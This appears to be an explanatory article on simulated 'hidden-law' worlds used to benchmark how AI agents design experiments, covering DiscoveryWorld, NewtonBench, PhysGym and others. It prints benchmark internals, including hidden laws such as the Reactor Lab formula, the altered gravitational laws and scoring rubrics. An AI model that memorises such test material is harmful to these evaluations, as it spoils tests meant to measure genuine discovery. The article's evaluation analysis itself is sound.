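# Simulated worlds with hidden ground truth for scoring how AI agents design experiments

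## What a hidden-law world is and how a session runs

A hidden-law world is a computer simulation for testing whether an AI system can find things out by experiment. A researcher writes the rule that governs the simulation and keeps it from the system. The system requests experiments, sees the results, and finally states the rule or predicts what will happen in cases it never tried. The researcher can then grade the answer against the rule. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) presents 22 such simulations, in which particles move under forces unlike those of real physics, such as gravity that weakens faster with distance than real gravity does, or a force that periodically reverses direction.

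The *world* is the simulator that returns a result for each experiment. The *hidden law* is the rule, equation or statistical model that generates those results. The *agent* is a language model, together with any tools and memory it has, that chooses experiments and reports a conclusion. A *design* is the settings of one experiment, such as where to place a probe and when to take a reading. The *budget* is the number or total cost of experiments the agent may run before it must answer. A *round* is one turn in which the agent requests one or more experiments and sees the results.

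*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025), a set of ten simulated environments, expresses the core of a hidden-law world as y ~ p(y | θ, d). The world draws a result y at random from a distribution that depends on the design d and the hidden quantities θ. After k experiments, the agent has k pairs of design and result, and it can use all of them to choose design k + 1.

### A session with two variables

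Suppose an invented world has two controls. The first, q, sets the strength of a source, from 0 to 5. The second, d, sets the distance of a probe from the source, from 1 to 5. The world returns the pull on the probe, plus random noise with a standard deviation (its typical size) of 0.3. The hidden law is pull = 12q / d^1.5, so the pull weakens with distance more slowly than gravity does. The agent knows the controls and the noise level, and has a budget of four experiments over three rounds.

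| Round | Request | Noisy result | Guess afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q = 1, d = 1; then q = 2, d = 1 | 12.2; 23.8 | About 12q at distance 1, effect of distance unknown |
| 2 | q = 1, d = 2 | 4.3 | Either 12q / d^1.5 or 12q × 0.35^(d − 1) |
| 3 | q = 5, d = 4 | 7.6 | 12q / d^1.5 |

The second round narrows the candidates most. A gravity-like law, which divides by d squared, would have given 3, and plain division by d would have given 6. Both miss the reading by more than four times the noise. Two formulas still fit, a power of the distance and an exponential decay. Both predict 4.2 at d = 2, so measuring there again would barely help the agent choose between them. At d = 4 with a weak source (q = 1), they predict 1.5 and 0.5, a gap only about three times the noise. With the source at full strength (q = 5), they predict 7.5 and 2.6. The agent sets q to 5, measures 7.6 at d = 4 and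 drops the exponential.

That last design is somewhat risky because it changes both settings at once and assumes that the pull stays proportional to q, which the agent has checked only between 1 and 2. The risk is reasonable with one experiment left, and a wrong law would give 7.6 only by coincidence.

The agent submits 12q / d^1.5. The evaluator can compare this formula with the hidden law directly or use a held-out test of cases the agent never observed. At q = 3, d = 3, the true pull and the formula's prediction are both 6.9. An agent that had stopped after the second round and picked the exponential would have predicted 4.4, even though its formula fitted every result it had seen.

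Working benchmarks follow the same steps but are more elaborate. In the worlds of Wiemann and colleagues, the agent submits a list of test particles, each with a position, velocity, charge and measurement times, and gets back noisy trajectories. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), which uses the same worlds, sets out the rules of a session. Each round may include several experiments, with up to ten measurement times each. The agent must run at least two rounds and must submit its answer by the final round. The answer consists of a Python function and a short written explanation. To pass, the function must predict unseen particles with a normalised error below 10%, and the explanation must score at least 0.9 out of 1 when a second language model marks it against a human-written rubric.

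Other benchmarks differ in their starting data, limits and grading. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), the agent starts with no observations and takes one action per turn, which can be running experiments, running Python code or submitting a formula. Turns are limited, so each turn spent on analysis leaves one fewer for experiments. The main grade depends on whether the formula has the same form as the simulator's, up to algebraic rearrangement. In *MaD Physics* (2026), the agent takes measurements under a strict budget and must then predict the future state of the system. In Murphy's *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), the agent can start with a small dataset. It received three experiments on enzyme reactions and chose 22 more, and on a simulated nerve cell it received two and chose eight more.

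### Four skills behind one grade

The invented agent needed four skills to get its answer right. It had to propose hypotheses, including a power of 1.5 that no textbook force law would suggest. It had to select experiments, such as the measurement at d = 4 with a strong source. It had to infer correctly from the results, recognizing that a reading of 4.3 ruled out an inverse-square law at that noise level. And it had to carry out the work with valid requests and code that runs. *Representation of research hypotheses* divides an automated laboratory's cycle in nearly the same way, into hypothesis formation, experiment selection, experiment execution and results interpretation.

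A failure in any of these skills can produce the same wrong formula. An agent will submit the exponential if it never thinks of a fractional power, if it spends its last experiment at d = 2, or if it reads 7.6 and misjudges what that result excludes. An agent can also fail at the fourth skill for reasons that have little to do with science. The instructions in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* require literal values in each request and forbid Python expressions, so an agent that writes a sensible range of settings as "range(...)" breaks the protocol.

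Two agents with similar total scores may therefore need different improvements. Wiemann and colleagues found mean explanation scores of 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.59 for GPT-5.5, the two strongest of the eleven models they tested. They attributed most of GPT-5.5's failures to not considering the right kind of law, while Claude Opus 4.7's failures were spread more across problems with experimental design and with checking its own work.

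The skills can be built as separate parts. In the agent that Murphy describes, a language model only proposes candidate models, while one numerical procedure weighs them against the data and another calculates which experiment would best tell them apart. But the parts still depend on each other. Gandhi and colleagues point out that scientists collect data to build better models and use better models to plan better experiments. In the invented session, an agent that had never thought of the exponential would have had no particular reason to test d = 4. Because a poor experiment can result from a missing hypothesis, it is hard to judge an agent's skill at choosing experiments just by looking at the ones it chose.

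### Why the evaluator must know the law

Real research has no answer key to check conclusions against, and the robot scientist Adam illustrates the problem. Adam was a laboratory of robotic arms, incubators and plate readers controlled by software that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, planned growth experiments to test them and interpreted the results. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) reports that Adam put forward 20 hypotheses about which genes encode 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of the hypotheses with its own experiments.

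People then had to check whether Adam was right. King, Rowland and colleagues (2009), in *The automation of science*, confirmed its conclusions through manual experiments. Sparkes and colleagues counted three conclusions verified by manual work and six more supported by a literature search. They judged one conclusion, about the gene YIL033C, incorrect. The gene is involved in regulating metabolism, which could explain the growth results equally well, and Adam's model of yeast could not represent that kind of control. This verdict is provisional, since the gene may also have the function Adam proposed.

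A simulation removes that labour. For this reason, Langley (2024), in *Integrated Systems for Computational Scientific Discovery*, recommends simulated environments that run on known principles. An evaluator can count how many parts of a law the system got right and how many experiments it needed. Wiemann and colleagues note that the usual alternative for systems that automate the whole research process is to have language models judge the quality of the papers they write. Those judgments don't establish whether the findings are true.

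An evaluator who knows the hidden law can always generate the correct outcome for any case they choose to test. But two different mechanisms can give much the same predictions for every experiment an agent could run. Murphy therefore scores predictions on new experiments and does not require the agent to recover one true mechanism.

The same ability makes it possible to test how well an agent selects experiments. Symbolic regression tests, which have a long history, require a program to find the equation behind a table of data. They can measure how well the program proposes and fits equations, but not how well it selects experiments, because whoever compiled the table has already selected them. If every row of a table from the invented world had d = 1 or d = 2, no analysis could separate a power law from an exponential, because a formula of either kind can fit the pull at two distances exactly.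 If the table included d = 4 with a strong source, the program would have the deciding result without having to choose the experiment. A simulator returns a result for whatever experiment the agent requests, including a wasteful one, so the agent faces the consequences of a bad choice. Wiemann and colleagues also run their worlds with randomly chosen starting positions, to compare an agent's own choices with data it did not choose.

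Murphy notes that passive observation typically cannot identify a model with hidden parts, because several explanations fit equally well, but that intervening in the system can distinguish them.

### Earlier programs and earlier worlds

Programs that make discoveries are much older than language models. DENDRAL, from the 1960s, worked out the structure of organic molecules from mass spectra (measurements of the fragments a molecule breaks into). BACON, from the 1970s, arrived at the ideal gas law and Coulomb's law by searching for combinations of variables that stay constant. Both started from measurements, and Langley observes that most work in the field has assumed that data is readily available.

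There were exceptions. BACON varied one factor at a time, though Sparkes and colleagues add that it relied on data a person entered or on simulated experiments. KEKADA planned experiments to follow up surprising results and retraced Hans Krebs's discovery of how the body makes urea. Fahrenheit, in 1990, ran controlled experiments on a portable electrochemistry laboratory and used the results to plan further ones. These demonstrations mostly did not measure how well a program chose its experiments. A program succeeded if it reached the known law, even if its experiments were only adequate.

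Work on robot scientists supplied such a measure. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) reports a test in which the system had to reconstruct parts of a yeast pathway that its builders had already modelled, so its answers could be checked. Its method of choosing experiments was competitive with human performance. It cost a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. These results come from one pathway and a system given a detailed logical model of the biology, so they provide little evidence about an experimenter that must also come up with the kind of law to look for.

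*Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) replaces the laboratory with a video game in which potions change the value of stones according to a "chemistry" that the game redraws each time from 167,424 possibilities. A reference player that knew the chemistry from the start averaged 288 points, an ideal observer that tracked every chemistry still consistent with the evidence averaged 284, and a player that used potions at random averaged 146. A competent player therefore loses few points by having to discover the chemistry through experiment. The better of two agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) scored 156, barely above random. It did no better in a symbolic version that needed no navigation or grasping, which suggests that difficulty with movement was not the cause. *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reported significant improvements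 on the symbolic version with an agent that plans ahead using a model of the game. Alchemy's main score counts points earned from stones, so it combines how well a player discovers the chemistry with how well it uses it, and players never have to state what they found.

*Interactive Visual Reasoning under Uncertainty* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to testing experimentation alone. Its world, IVRE, adapts an experiment from child psychology. A machine lights up when at least one object on it is a "blicket", and the agent must work out which of nine objects are blickets. It sees four demonstrations, then has up to ten steps to run its own trials. Two of the tested programs used the same exhaustive search to interpret results and differed only in how they chose trials. The one that tested the single most uncertain object solved 84% of episodes, and the one that tested random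 groups solved 34%. Human participants solved 98%, and an early version of GPT-4 solved 26%.

The two search programs draw inferences in the same way, so the gap between their results is clear evidence that the selection of experiments matters. IVRE has no law to discover, because the machine always works by the same rule. The agent only has to identify which one to four objects are blickets, and there are 255 possible answers before any evidence. Xu and colleagues list the simple causal structure and the synthetic setting as limitations.

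Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022) built richer surroundings in *ScienceWorld*, a text-based house of ten locations with a kitchen, a workshop and working models of heat, electricity and plant growth. Its 30 tasks come from elementary school science. To find out whether a fork conducts electricity, an agent must fetch it, wire it into a circuit with a battery and a bulb, see whether the bulb lights, and put the fork in the correct box. The score rises as the agent completes steps. This tests how well an agent carries out experiments far more thoroughly than a list of numerical settings does, but the scientific laws are the familiar ones and the task often dictates the experiment. Some tasks do hide a property, such as whether a material conducts or how much friction a slope has, so *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) slightly overstates the case when it describes the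 uncertainty in ScienceWorld as limited to where objects are.

Jansen, Côté and colleagues (2024), in *DiscoveryWorld*, judged that Alchemy and IVRE test only the systematic-search part of discovery and that ScienceWorld requires neither new ideas nor systematic search. They built a simulated laboratory meant to require the whole discovery cycle. Because the newer worlds require more of an agent, a single score from them is harder to interpret.

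Such an evaluation raises two questions. The first is what a score in a hidden-law world shows about how well an agent selects experiments, since three other skills also affect that score. The second is whether scores predict performance in real research, where nobody knows the law.

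## Building a simulated laboratory, as in DiscoveryWorld

DiscoveryWorld puts an agent in an invented space colony on Planet X, where it walks around, measures things with instruments and uses what it learns to complete a practical task. Jansen and colleagues wrote the simulation from scratch, so they had to define both the properties of its objects, such as a crystal's weight, and the criteria for judging whether an agent understands them.

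The colony is a grid of 32 by 32 tiles. Each tile holds objects, and one object can hold another, such as a jar on a table. Every object has a list of properties, of which more than 60 are in common use. They include practical ones, such as whether an agent can pick the object up, and physical quantities such as temperature, density, acidity and radiation level. The agent can learn many of these quantities only by using the right instrument. At each step the agent receives a text description of what is within about three tiles of it, and optionally a picture.

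The agent then takes one of 14 actions. It can move around, take or drop objects, open doors, talk to colonists, or use one object on another, which is how it measures things. Language models are generally poor at navigating, so Jansen and colleagues gave them two extra actions. One teleports the agent to a named place, such as the science lab, and the other puts it beside any object it has already seen.

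The tasks come from eight themes, each with an Easy, a Normal and a Challenge version.

| Theme | What the agent must find out | What the Challenge version involves |
|---|---|---|
| Proteomics | Which animal species has unusual protein levels | Three proteins to compare |
| Chemistry | Which mixture removes rust | Four chemicals in the right proportions |
| Archaeology | Which buried artifact is oldest | Working out which of four radioisotopes tracks age |
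| Reactor Lab | Which crystal property sets the resonance frequency, and how | A quadratic relation |
| Plant Nutrients | Which soil nutrients a seed needs | A logical rule, such as one nutrient or another but not both |
| Space Sick | Why colonists fall ill after eating local food | Finding a new way to detect the cause |
| Rocket Science | Properties of the planet, to put into known formulas | Properties of the rocket fuels as well |
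| Translation | What words in an unknown language mean | A verb, an amount, a colour and an item |

A random seed turns each of these 24 templates into a particular task by setting the hidden values and placing the objects. The official benchmark uses five seeds per template, which makes 120 tasks. In the original tests, agents had up to 100 steps for an Easy task and 1,000 for the others. With GPT-4o, a full run cost an estimated $3,360 for each of the two cheaper agents and $8,400 for the most expensive.

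Jansen and colleagues also wrote ten unit tests, short tasks that require everyday competence but no discovery. In one, the agent measures an object with a given instrument and puts it in the container that matches the reading. In others, the agent carries an object to a colonist, gets through a house with locked doors, or warns three moving colonists that it is about to rain.

### Finding the law in the Reactor Lab

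In the Reactor Lab, the agent must put crystals into reactors and tune each reactor to its crystal's resonance frequency. The Normal version has two crystals with known frequencies and two with unknown ones. Five instruments in the adjoining science lab measure density, temperature, radioactivity, size and spectrum. The frequency depends linearly on just one of these properties. In the task whose scorecard Jansen and colleagues published, the hidden law is frequency = 96 × density reading + 102.

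The agent can't tell from the two known crystals alone which property determines the frequency. Suppose the first crystal has a density reading of 2, a temperature reading of 10 and a frequency of 294, and the second has a density reading of 5, a temperature reading of 34 and a frequency of 582. A line fitted to the density readings gives the true law. But a line fitted to the temperature readings, 12 × temperature + 174, matches both crystals equally well, because a straight line can pass through any two points. The other three properties will also fit, as long as their readings differ between the two crystals.

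Suppose the agent has to make predictions for a third crystal, with a density reading of 3.5 and a temperature reading of 20. The density formula predicts a frequency of 438, and the temperature formula predicts 414. According to *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a reactor activates only within 2 hertz of the correct frequency, so tuning it to 438 is both the last step of the job and the experiment that decides between the formulas. But if the third crystal's temperature reading were 22, both formulas would predict 438, and the agent would learn more by trying the fourth.

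The Challenge version has the same structure. It supplies three known crystals and a quadratic relation, and a quadratic curve can pass through any three points with different readings. The Easy version supplies only the correct instrument, so the agent doesn't have to choose a property and just has to find a slope.

### Grading completion, procedure and knowledge

Jansen and colleagues grade each attempt in three ways. This is their scorecard for the task above, slightly reworded.

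| Grade | What earns it | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Finishing the task | Yes or no |
| Procedure | Picking up each crystal | 4 |
| Procedure | Using each instrument on at least one crystal | 5 |
| Procedure | Measuring each crystal with the densitometer | 4 |
| Procedure | Changing the settings of the two unknown reactors | 2 |
| Procedure | Setting those two reactors correctly | 2 |
| Procedure | Activating the reactors | 4 |
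| Knowledge | Stating that frequency depends on the density reading | 1 |
| Knowledge | Stating the linear formula, with 96 and 102 | 1 |

(The listed procedure items add up to 21, although the published card gives a total of 25.)

The simulator computes the first two grades automatically. To grade knowledge, a person or a language model reads what the agent wrote and answers each question with a 1 or a 0.

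An agent can do well on one of the three grades and badly on another. If it tries one frequency after another until the reactors start, it will complete the task but get no points for knowledge. It can also get full marks for knowledge but fail the task, by working out the formula and then putting a crystal in the wrong place. The procedure grade is the easiest to score well on, because an agent can collect 15 of the 21 listed points by carrying crystals around, measuring them with every instrument and changing the two unknown reactors to any setting.

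### The results from 2024

Jansen and colleagues tested three agents, all running on GPT-4o. The ReAct agent writes a thought, takes an action, sees the result and repeats. It can see at most about the last 40 steps. Plan+Execute writes a plan one step at a time and hands each step to a ReAct agent. Hypothesizer keeps notes of its hypotheses and measurements, and updates them after every action.

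ReAct completed the most tasks, with 38% of the Easy tasks and 18% of both the Normal and the Challenge tasks. Hypothesizer did best on knowledge in the Easy tasks, at 34%, but scored 8% in the Challenge tasks. None of the three agents completed any Reactor Lab tasks, even in the Easy version, but ReAct earned 20% of the knowledge marks in the Normal version. In the Normal version of Plant Nutrients, ReAct completed 60% of the tasks but earned no knowledge marks.

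Eleven scientists with master's degrees or doctorates in the natural sciences attempted the 16 Normal and Challenge tasks. They averaged 66% for completion and 55% for knowledge. Their completion rates ranged from 100% on several tasks to 11% on the Challenge versions of Space Sick and Rocket Science. In the Normal version of the Reactor Lab, 60% of them got the reactors running, but their knowledge score was 36%.

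The comparison with the agents is rough. The scientists all played one seed of each task, while the agents played five, and a person graded the scientists' notes. The scientists had an hour per task, and the 1,000-step limit did not apply to them. On the Challenge version of Space Sick, they took 3,458 steps on average. But the gap of nearly 50 percentage points in completion is too large for these differences to explain, particularly since the scientists also did far better on themes where they needed only a few hundred steps.

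### What later models have scored

GPT-4o is now an old model, and the later evidence is patchy. *Evaluating agents for scientific discovery*, published in April 2026 by Ai2, the institute that developed DiscoveryWorld, says that some of the best systems complete only about 20% of the harder tasks, compared with about 70% for human scientists. But it doesn't name the models behind this figure, and in it Jansen refers to the best systems of a year earlier, so the 20% should not be read as a score for 2026 models.

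Two papers from October 2026 tested newer models on parts of the benchmark. Wang, Yuan and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on new versions of the Reactor Lab and Plant Nutrients, with 12 tasks at each difficulty and 320 actions per task. In the Reactor Lab, neither a plain ReAct agent nor the Hypothesizer agent completed any tasks. The ReAct agent scored zero for knowledge, but 70% for procedure at Normal difficulty and 65% at Challenge. With EvoBelief, their proposed system, the same model completed ten of the 12 Normal tasks and seven of the 12 Challenge tasks.

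That is a big jump, but EvoBelief's code did much of the scientific work in place of the model. The code fits candidate formulas to the measurements, sets up experiments and accepts a formula only after the formula has correctly predicted a crystal left out of the fit. The ReAct agent's scores suggest that GPT-5.4 could do most of the carrying and measuring without help, and that its main failure was not turning its readings into a tested formula.

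*Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports results for GLM-5.3-Flash on 16 Easy tasks. The model completed seven as a plain ReAct agent and 15 inside a harness (the software around the model that manages its input, tools and memory) that another AI agent had improved over several rounds of practice. The practice tasks came from the same eight themes but used different seeds. Jansen and colleagues allow this kind of training as a separate setting, but the result isn't comparable with the 2024 scores because the agents tested then had never seen DiscoveryWorld. An agent that has practised on the Easy Reactor Lab, for example, can learn in advance that frequency is proportional to one reading, and then only has to find the slope. Gao and colleagues did not report knowledge scores.

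Success on practice seeds also may not carry over to new ones. In RSI-Bench's *Improve a Scientific Discovery Agent*, an exercise with no named author, an AI system rewrote a weak harness for the Challenge versions of Chemistry and Space Sick. One rewritten harness completed all three Chemistry practice tasks but neither of the two hidden ones. The sample is tiny and the source is weak, but the result is a good reason to keep some seeds secret.

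Nobody appears to have published results for a 2026 model on all 120 DiscoveryWorld tasks. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 apparently have no DiscoveryWorld scores, though they solved 48 and 38 of the 80 worlds in a different benchmark, *Unsatz* (2026). It is unknown whether today's strongest models could finish most of DiscoveryWorld's tasks. The GPT-4o results don't answer this question, and recent partial results show that the answer would depend heavily on the harness.

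### How much of the score reflects experiment selection

The human scientists tested in DiscoveryWorld took an average of 717 steps per task, and 628 of those were movements. Agents can avoid some of this walking by teleporting, but they still have to face the right object, keep hold of the right crystal and remember readings they took hundreds of steps ago. A ReAct agent that sees only the last 40 steps loses an early measurement unless it keeps repeating it in its thoughts. Any of these problems can make an attempt fail even if the agent chose its experiments well.

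The unit tests were meant to separate such problems from weaknesses in discovery. The agents completed between 44% and 64% of them, and Jansen and colleagues concluded that the agents were competent at many of the components of discovery but couldn't combine them. But Hypothesizer succeeded in every attempt at six of the tests, including the one with the measuring instrument, and at most one time in five on the other four, which involve doors, keys, finding a room and catching moving colonists.

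Those results show which everyday skills an agent lacks, but not how many discovery tasks it failed as a result. The unit tests are also much shorter than most of the discovery tasks. A more direct control, which none of the ten unit tests provides, would be to give the agent the formula at the start of a Reactor Lab task and see whether it can get the reactors running. If it can't, its failure in the ordinary version is not evidence that it chose poor experiments.

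Even an agent with no trouble moving around would not need to be very selective about what it measures. Four crystals and five instruments allow only 20 combinations, so an agent with 1,000 steps has enough to try them all. It also scores higher if it uses every instrument. An agent that had good reason to go straight to the densitometer would lose four procedure points for ignoring the others, and would earn none for taking fewer measurements.

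Other themes leave the agent even less to choose. Proteomics mostly requires measuring every species with the same meter. Plant Nutrients starts with a pilot field of 12 seeds, some already sprouted, and in the Normal version the agent can infer the rule from those. Chemistry is a better test of how an agent chooses experiments, because the rust fades more as the mixture gets closer to the right one, so a good experimenter can use each result to choose the next mixture. But an agent completes the task whether it needs five trials or fifty.

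An agent can also finish a task without understanding it. Jansen and colleagues saw some people get stuck and resort to brute force, such as trying every possible crystal frequency. Wang, Yuan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in GPT-5.4. In the Challenge version of Plant Nutrients, two of their comparison agents completed 75% of the tasks with a knowledge score of zero. An agent could do that by copying the soil from a spot where a seed had sprouted, without working out which nutrients mattered.

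The knowledge grade detects these cases, so reports of completion should always include it. But a high score on both doesn't show that the agent selected its experiments well, because it could have measured everything first and found the law afterwards. DiscoveryWorld is a reasonable test of whether an agent can complete a whole investigation, but a poor test of experiment selection.

### Why the rules are realistic

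Jansen and colleagues kept the rules of DiscoveryWorld simple but realistic so that agents could sensibly apply what they already know. They contrast it with games such as NetHack, whose invented rules don't always reward good scientific choices.

Real-world knowledge helps an agent in the Archaeology theme. In the Challenge version, the agent has three artifacts of known period, made of stone, bronze and iron, and a meter that reads four radioisotopes. It needs to know that a radioisotope decays, so older objects contain less of it, and that stone tools came before bronze ones and bronze before iron. It can then check which reading rises from stone to bronze to iron, and use that radioisotope to find the oldest of the unknown artifacts. If radioisotopes built up with age on Planet X, an agent that knew some physics could do worse than one that knew none. Real-world knowledge also helps in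 Rocket Science, where an agent can measure the planet's radius by adapting the method Eratosthenes used for the Earth.

Ai2 argues that the fictional settings prevent an agent from recalling an answer it was supposed to discover. This is right for the specific values, since no textbook lists 96 and 102 as the constants of a quantum crystal, but less convincing for the form of the law. Most people would first try a straight line on a table of readings, and a language model has seen many examples of that. Success in the Reactor Lab is therefore weak evidence that an agent could come up with an unfamiliar kind of law. Some later benchmarks alter the laws themselves to test this ability.

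## Hiding a law the model cannot recall

A language model that has read thousands of physics texts may recognise a textbook law after one experiment, or before any. It can then give the right answer without showing that it can choose experiments or learn from them. Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, measured how often models could answer from recall alone on an earlier test, LSR-Transform, whose builders had rearranged known equations to make them harder to recognise. They gave models the names of the variables but no data. GPT-4.1 produced the correct formula for 35% of the questions and o4-mini for 34%, whereas the much older GPT-3.5-turbo had managed 2%. When asked for the mass of an oscillator, given its stored energy, amplitude and two frequencies, o4-mini wrote down the standard expression for the energy and solved it for the mass.

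Rearranging an equation therefore no longer hides it. Builders of hidden-law worlds have also tried altering known equations, inventing unfamiliar physics, withholding information about the setting, and deleting part of a real model.

### Altering known equations

Zheng and colleagues took 12 textbook laws from different areas of physics, including Newton's law of gravitation, and changed their mathematics. A change can replace one operator with another, such as multiplication with addition, or alter a number, such as an exponent. An easy law has one or two changes, a medium law adds one or two more to the easy law, and a hard law adds one or two more to the medium law.

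| Version | Force between masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r |
|---|---|
| Textbook | G m₁m₂ / r² |
| Easy | G′ m₁m₂ / r^1.5 |
| Medium | G′ (m₁m₂)² / r^1.5 |
| Hard | G′ (m₁ + m₂)² / r^1.5 |

The constant G′ takes whatever units keep the equation consistent. With three series for each textbook law, there are 108 altered laws.

Each law appears in three settings, for a total of 324 tasks. In the simplest, the agent sets the inputs and observes the law's output. In the other two, the law is one part of a larger system. To find an altered law for the speed of sound, for example, the agent sets the properties of a gas and the distance to a wall, but can measure only how long an echo takes to return. The prompt gives the echo time as twice the distance divided by the speed, so an echo that takes 0.5 seconds to return from a wall 100 metres away means a speed of 400 metres per second. The agent has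 up to ten rounds of 20 experiments each. Its formula counts as correct if it has the right form, whatever the value of the constant.

GPT-5 did best of the eleven models, with 72.9% of its answers correct, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 65.0%. GPT-5's score fell from 92% on easy laws in the simplest setting to 30% on hard laws in the most complex one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 99% to 14%. The other nine models all scored below 5% on hard laws in the most complex setting. These are 2025 models, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current ones would do.

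Every model that Zheng and colleagues tried scored zero when given no data. That is good evidence that models could not recall the altered laws in 2025. But their paper prints all 108 laws, so a model trained on it could have memorised them. Anyone using the benchmark now should repeat the no-data test for each new model.

Memory can still help an agent that scores zero without data. The agent knows that it is looking for a force between two masses, and the easy law is at most two changes away from a textbook formula it remembers. It can start from that formula, see how the data differ from it and try nearby alternatives. Scientists often work this way too, but it is much easier than finding a law with no starting point.

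A model can also go wrong by relying on a law it remembers. In one run on the easy gravitational law, GPT-4.1 set both masses to 2 and measured a force of 3.34 × 10⁻⁵ at distance 4 and 1.18 × 10⁻⁵ at distance 8. Doubling the distance divided the force by 2.8, whereas an inverse-square law would divide it by 4. GPT-4.1 submitted the inverse-square law anyway, although its formula predicts only half the force it had measured at distance 4. When it could run Python code, it searched through possible exponents and found 1.5. Its experiments were good enough in both runs, but in the first it failed because it could not do the arithmetic and fell back on the law it remembered.

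This remedy makes laws more complicated as well as less familiar, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. An agent might fail on (m₁ + m₂)² / r^1.5 because no textbook contains it or because a sum inside a square is hard to spot in a table of numbers. We can't tell these causes apart by looking at the fall in scores from easy to hard.

### Inventing unfamiliar physics

The worlds of Wiemann and colleagues depart further from the textbook. Most of them follow one general force law:

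F(i←j) = F_mag(r, qᵢ, qⱼ, t) · r̂

This is the force on particle i from particle j. It acts along the line between them (the direction r̂), and its strength F_mag can depend on the distance r between them, their charges qᵢ and qⱼ, and the time t. "Charge" here means any property that determines how a particle takes part in a force, so mass is the charge for gravity.

Each particle has two charges. Its source charge s sets how strongly it generates a field, and its response charge c sets how strongly the fields of other particles act on it. Suppose the force on a particle is its response charge times the other particle's source charge, divided by the distance between them. Particle A has s = 3 and c = 1, particle B has s = 1 and c = 1, and they are one unit apart. The force on B is then 3, while the force on A is 1. Real particles pull on each other equally hard, so an agent that assumes this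 will model the simulated world incorrectly. A particle with s = 0 is a pure probe, which responds to the field without disturbing it, and one with c = 0 is a pure source.

Wiemann and colleagues have published 11 of their 22 worlds. These seven show the range.

| World | What the agent isn't told |
|---|---|
| Screened force | The attraction fades exponentially at long range |
| Oscillator | The strength follows a cosine in time, so attraction turns into repulsion and back |
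| Dark matter | Ten invisible bodies act on the agent's five probes, alongside 20 visible ones |
| Three species | The 30 background particles belong to three types, one of which repels |
| Ether | Particles drift in one preferred direction, on top of a central pull |
| Hubble flow | Space carries particles outward, on top of a central pull |
| Extra dimension | The force changes between 1/r and 1/r² with distance, because space has a further dimension |

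Future models may learn the published worlds from their training data, a problem NewtonBench now has too. The other 11 worlds are private, which protects them from this. A growing gap between an agent's scores on the published and private worlds would be a sign that it had learned the published ones.

Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the worlds on a single attempt, and GPT-5.5 passed 21.7%. Wiemann and colleagues also report pass@5, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds, which was 50.0% (11 worlds) for Claude Opus 4.7 and 36.4% (eight worlds) for GPT-5.5. The best open model, Qwen3.5, passed 4.5% on a single attempt and 9.1% with five, and four of the eleven models never passed a world. Even the two strongest models consistently failed where they had to uncover hidden structure, such as the three species, the dark matter or the extra dimension.

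These results are a baseline and may understate what the best agents can do now. Wiemann and colleagues ran both leading models at their default reasoning settings and point out that more reasoning could raise the scores. Stronger models have also appeared since, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Finding a law in one run out of five shows that an agent is able to do it, but a scientist who relied on a single run would usually get a wrong answer.

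This approach takes more human work than altering equations. A person has to devise each world and write a rubric for its explanation, which is why there are only 22. Each world accounts for 4.5 percentage points, so the gap between the two leaders at five attempts is a difference of three worlds.

A world with an unfamiliar law can also behave much like one with a textbook law. One of the published worlds has "fractional" gravity, which comes from an unusual field equation. An agent running on Qwen3.5 submitted an ordinary inverse-square law for it, and that formula predicted the held-out particles almost perfectly. The language model that graded the agent's explanation gave it only half marks because the explanation missed the unusual equation. Designers should first run the obvious textbook laws through the held-out test, and change the world if one of them passes.

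### Controlling what the agent is told

Another approach keeps the law unchanged but hides what it describes. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) turned 97 physics problems into simulations that can each reveal their setting at four levels of detail.

| Level | Description of the problem | Meaning of each variable | Ordinary variable names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
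| 3 | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | No |

With a pendulum, for example, an agent at level 1 learns that it is timing the swing of a weight on a string, so it can write down T = 2π√(L/g) without running an experiment. At level 4, the agent has an input called var_1 and an unnamed output, so it has to vary the input and notice that the output doubles when var_1 goes from 1 to 4.

Removing clues has an advantage over altering laws because the same problem appears with and without its clues. If an agent solves a problem at level 1 but fails it at level 4, it depended on the removed information.

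Because the hidden law is a real one, a model may still recognise it from its numbers. With lengths in metres, the pendulum returns 2.006 for an input of 1 and 4.012 for an input of 4. Even without any names, a model could recognise 2.006 as 2π divided by the square root of 9.81, the acceleration due to gravity. Removing the names also removes useful evidence, because an agent told which inputs are lengths and which are masses can legitimately rule out formulas whose units don't match. A drop from level 1 to level 4 therefore reflects both the lost chance to recall the law and the loss of this evidence.

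Gandhi and colleagues ran the BoxingGym environments with and without a description of the setting, and concluded that models often predicted better after ten experiments if they had not been given the description. In an experiment on patience, for example, they told one agent that it was observing how people choose between immediate and delayed rewards, and told another only that it would receive three values.

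The detailed results for GPT-4o are more mixed. It attempted eight prediction tasks both with and without context, and its average error was lower with context on four, lower without it on three and the same on one. On five of the eight tasks, the difference was no larger than the uncertainty in the results, which come from only five runs each. Context therefore seems to have made no consistent difference to GPT-4o.

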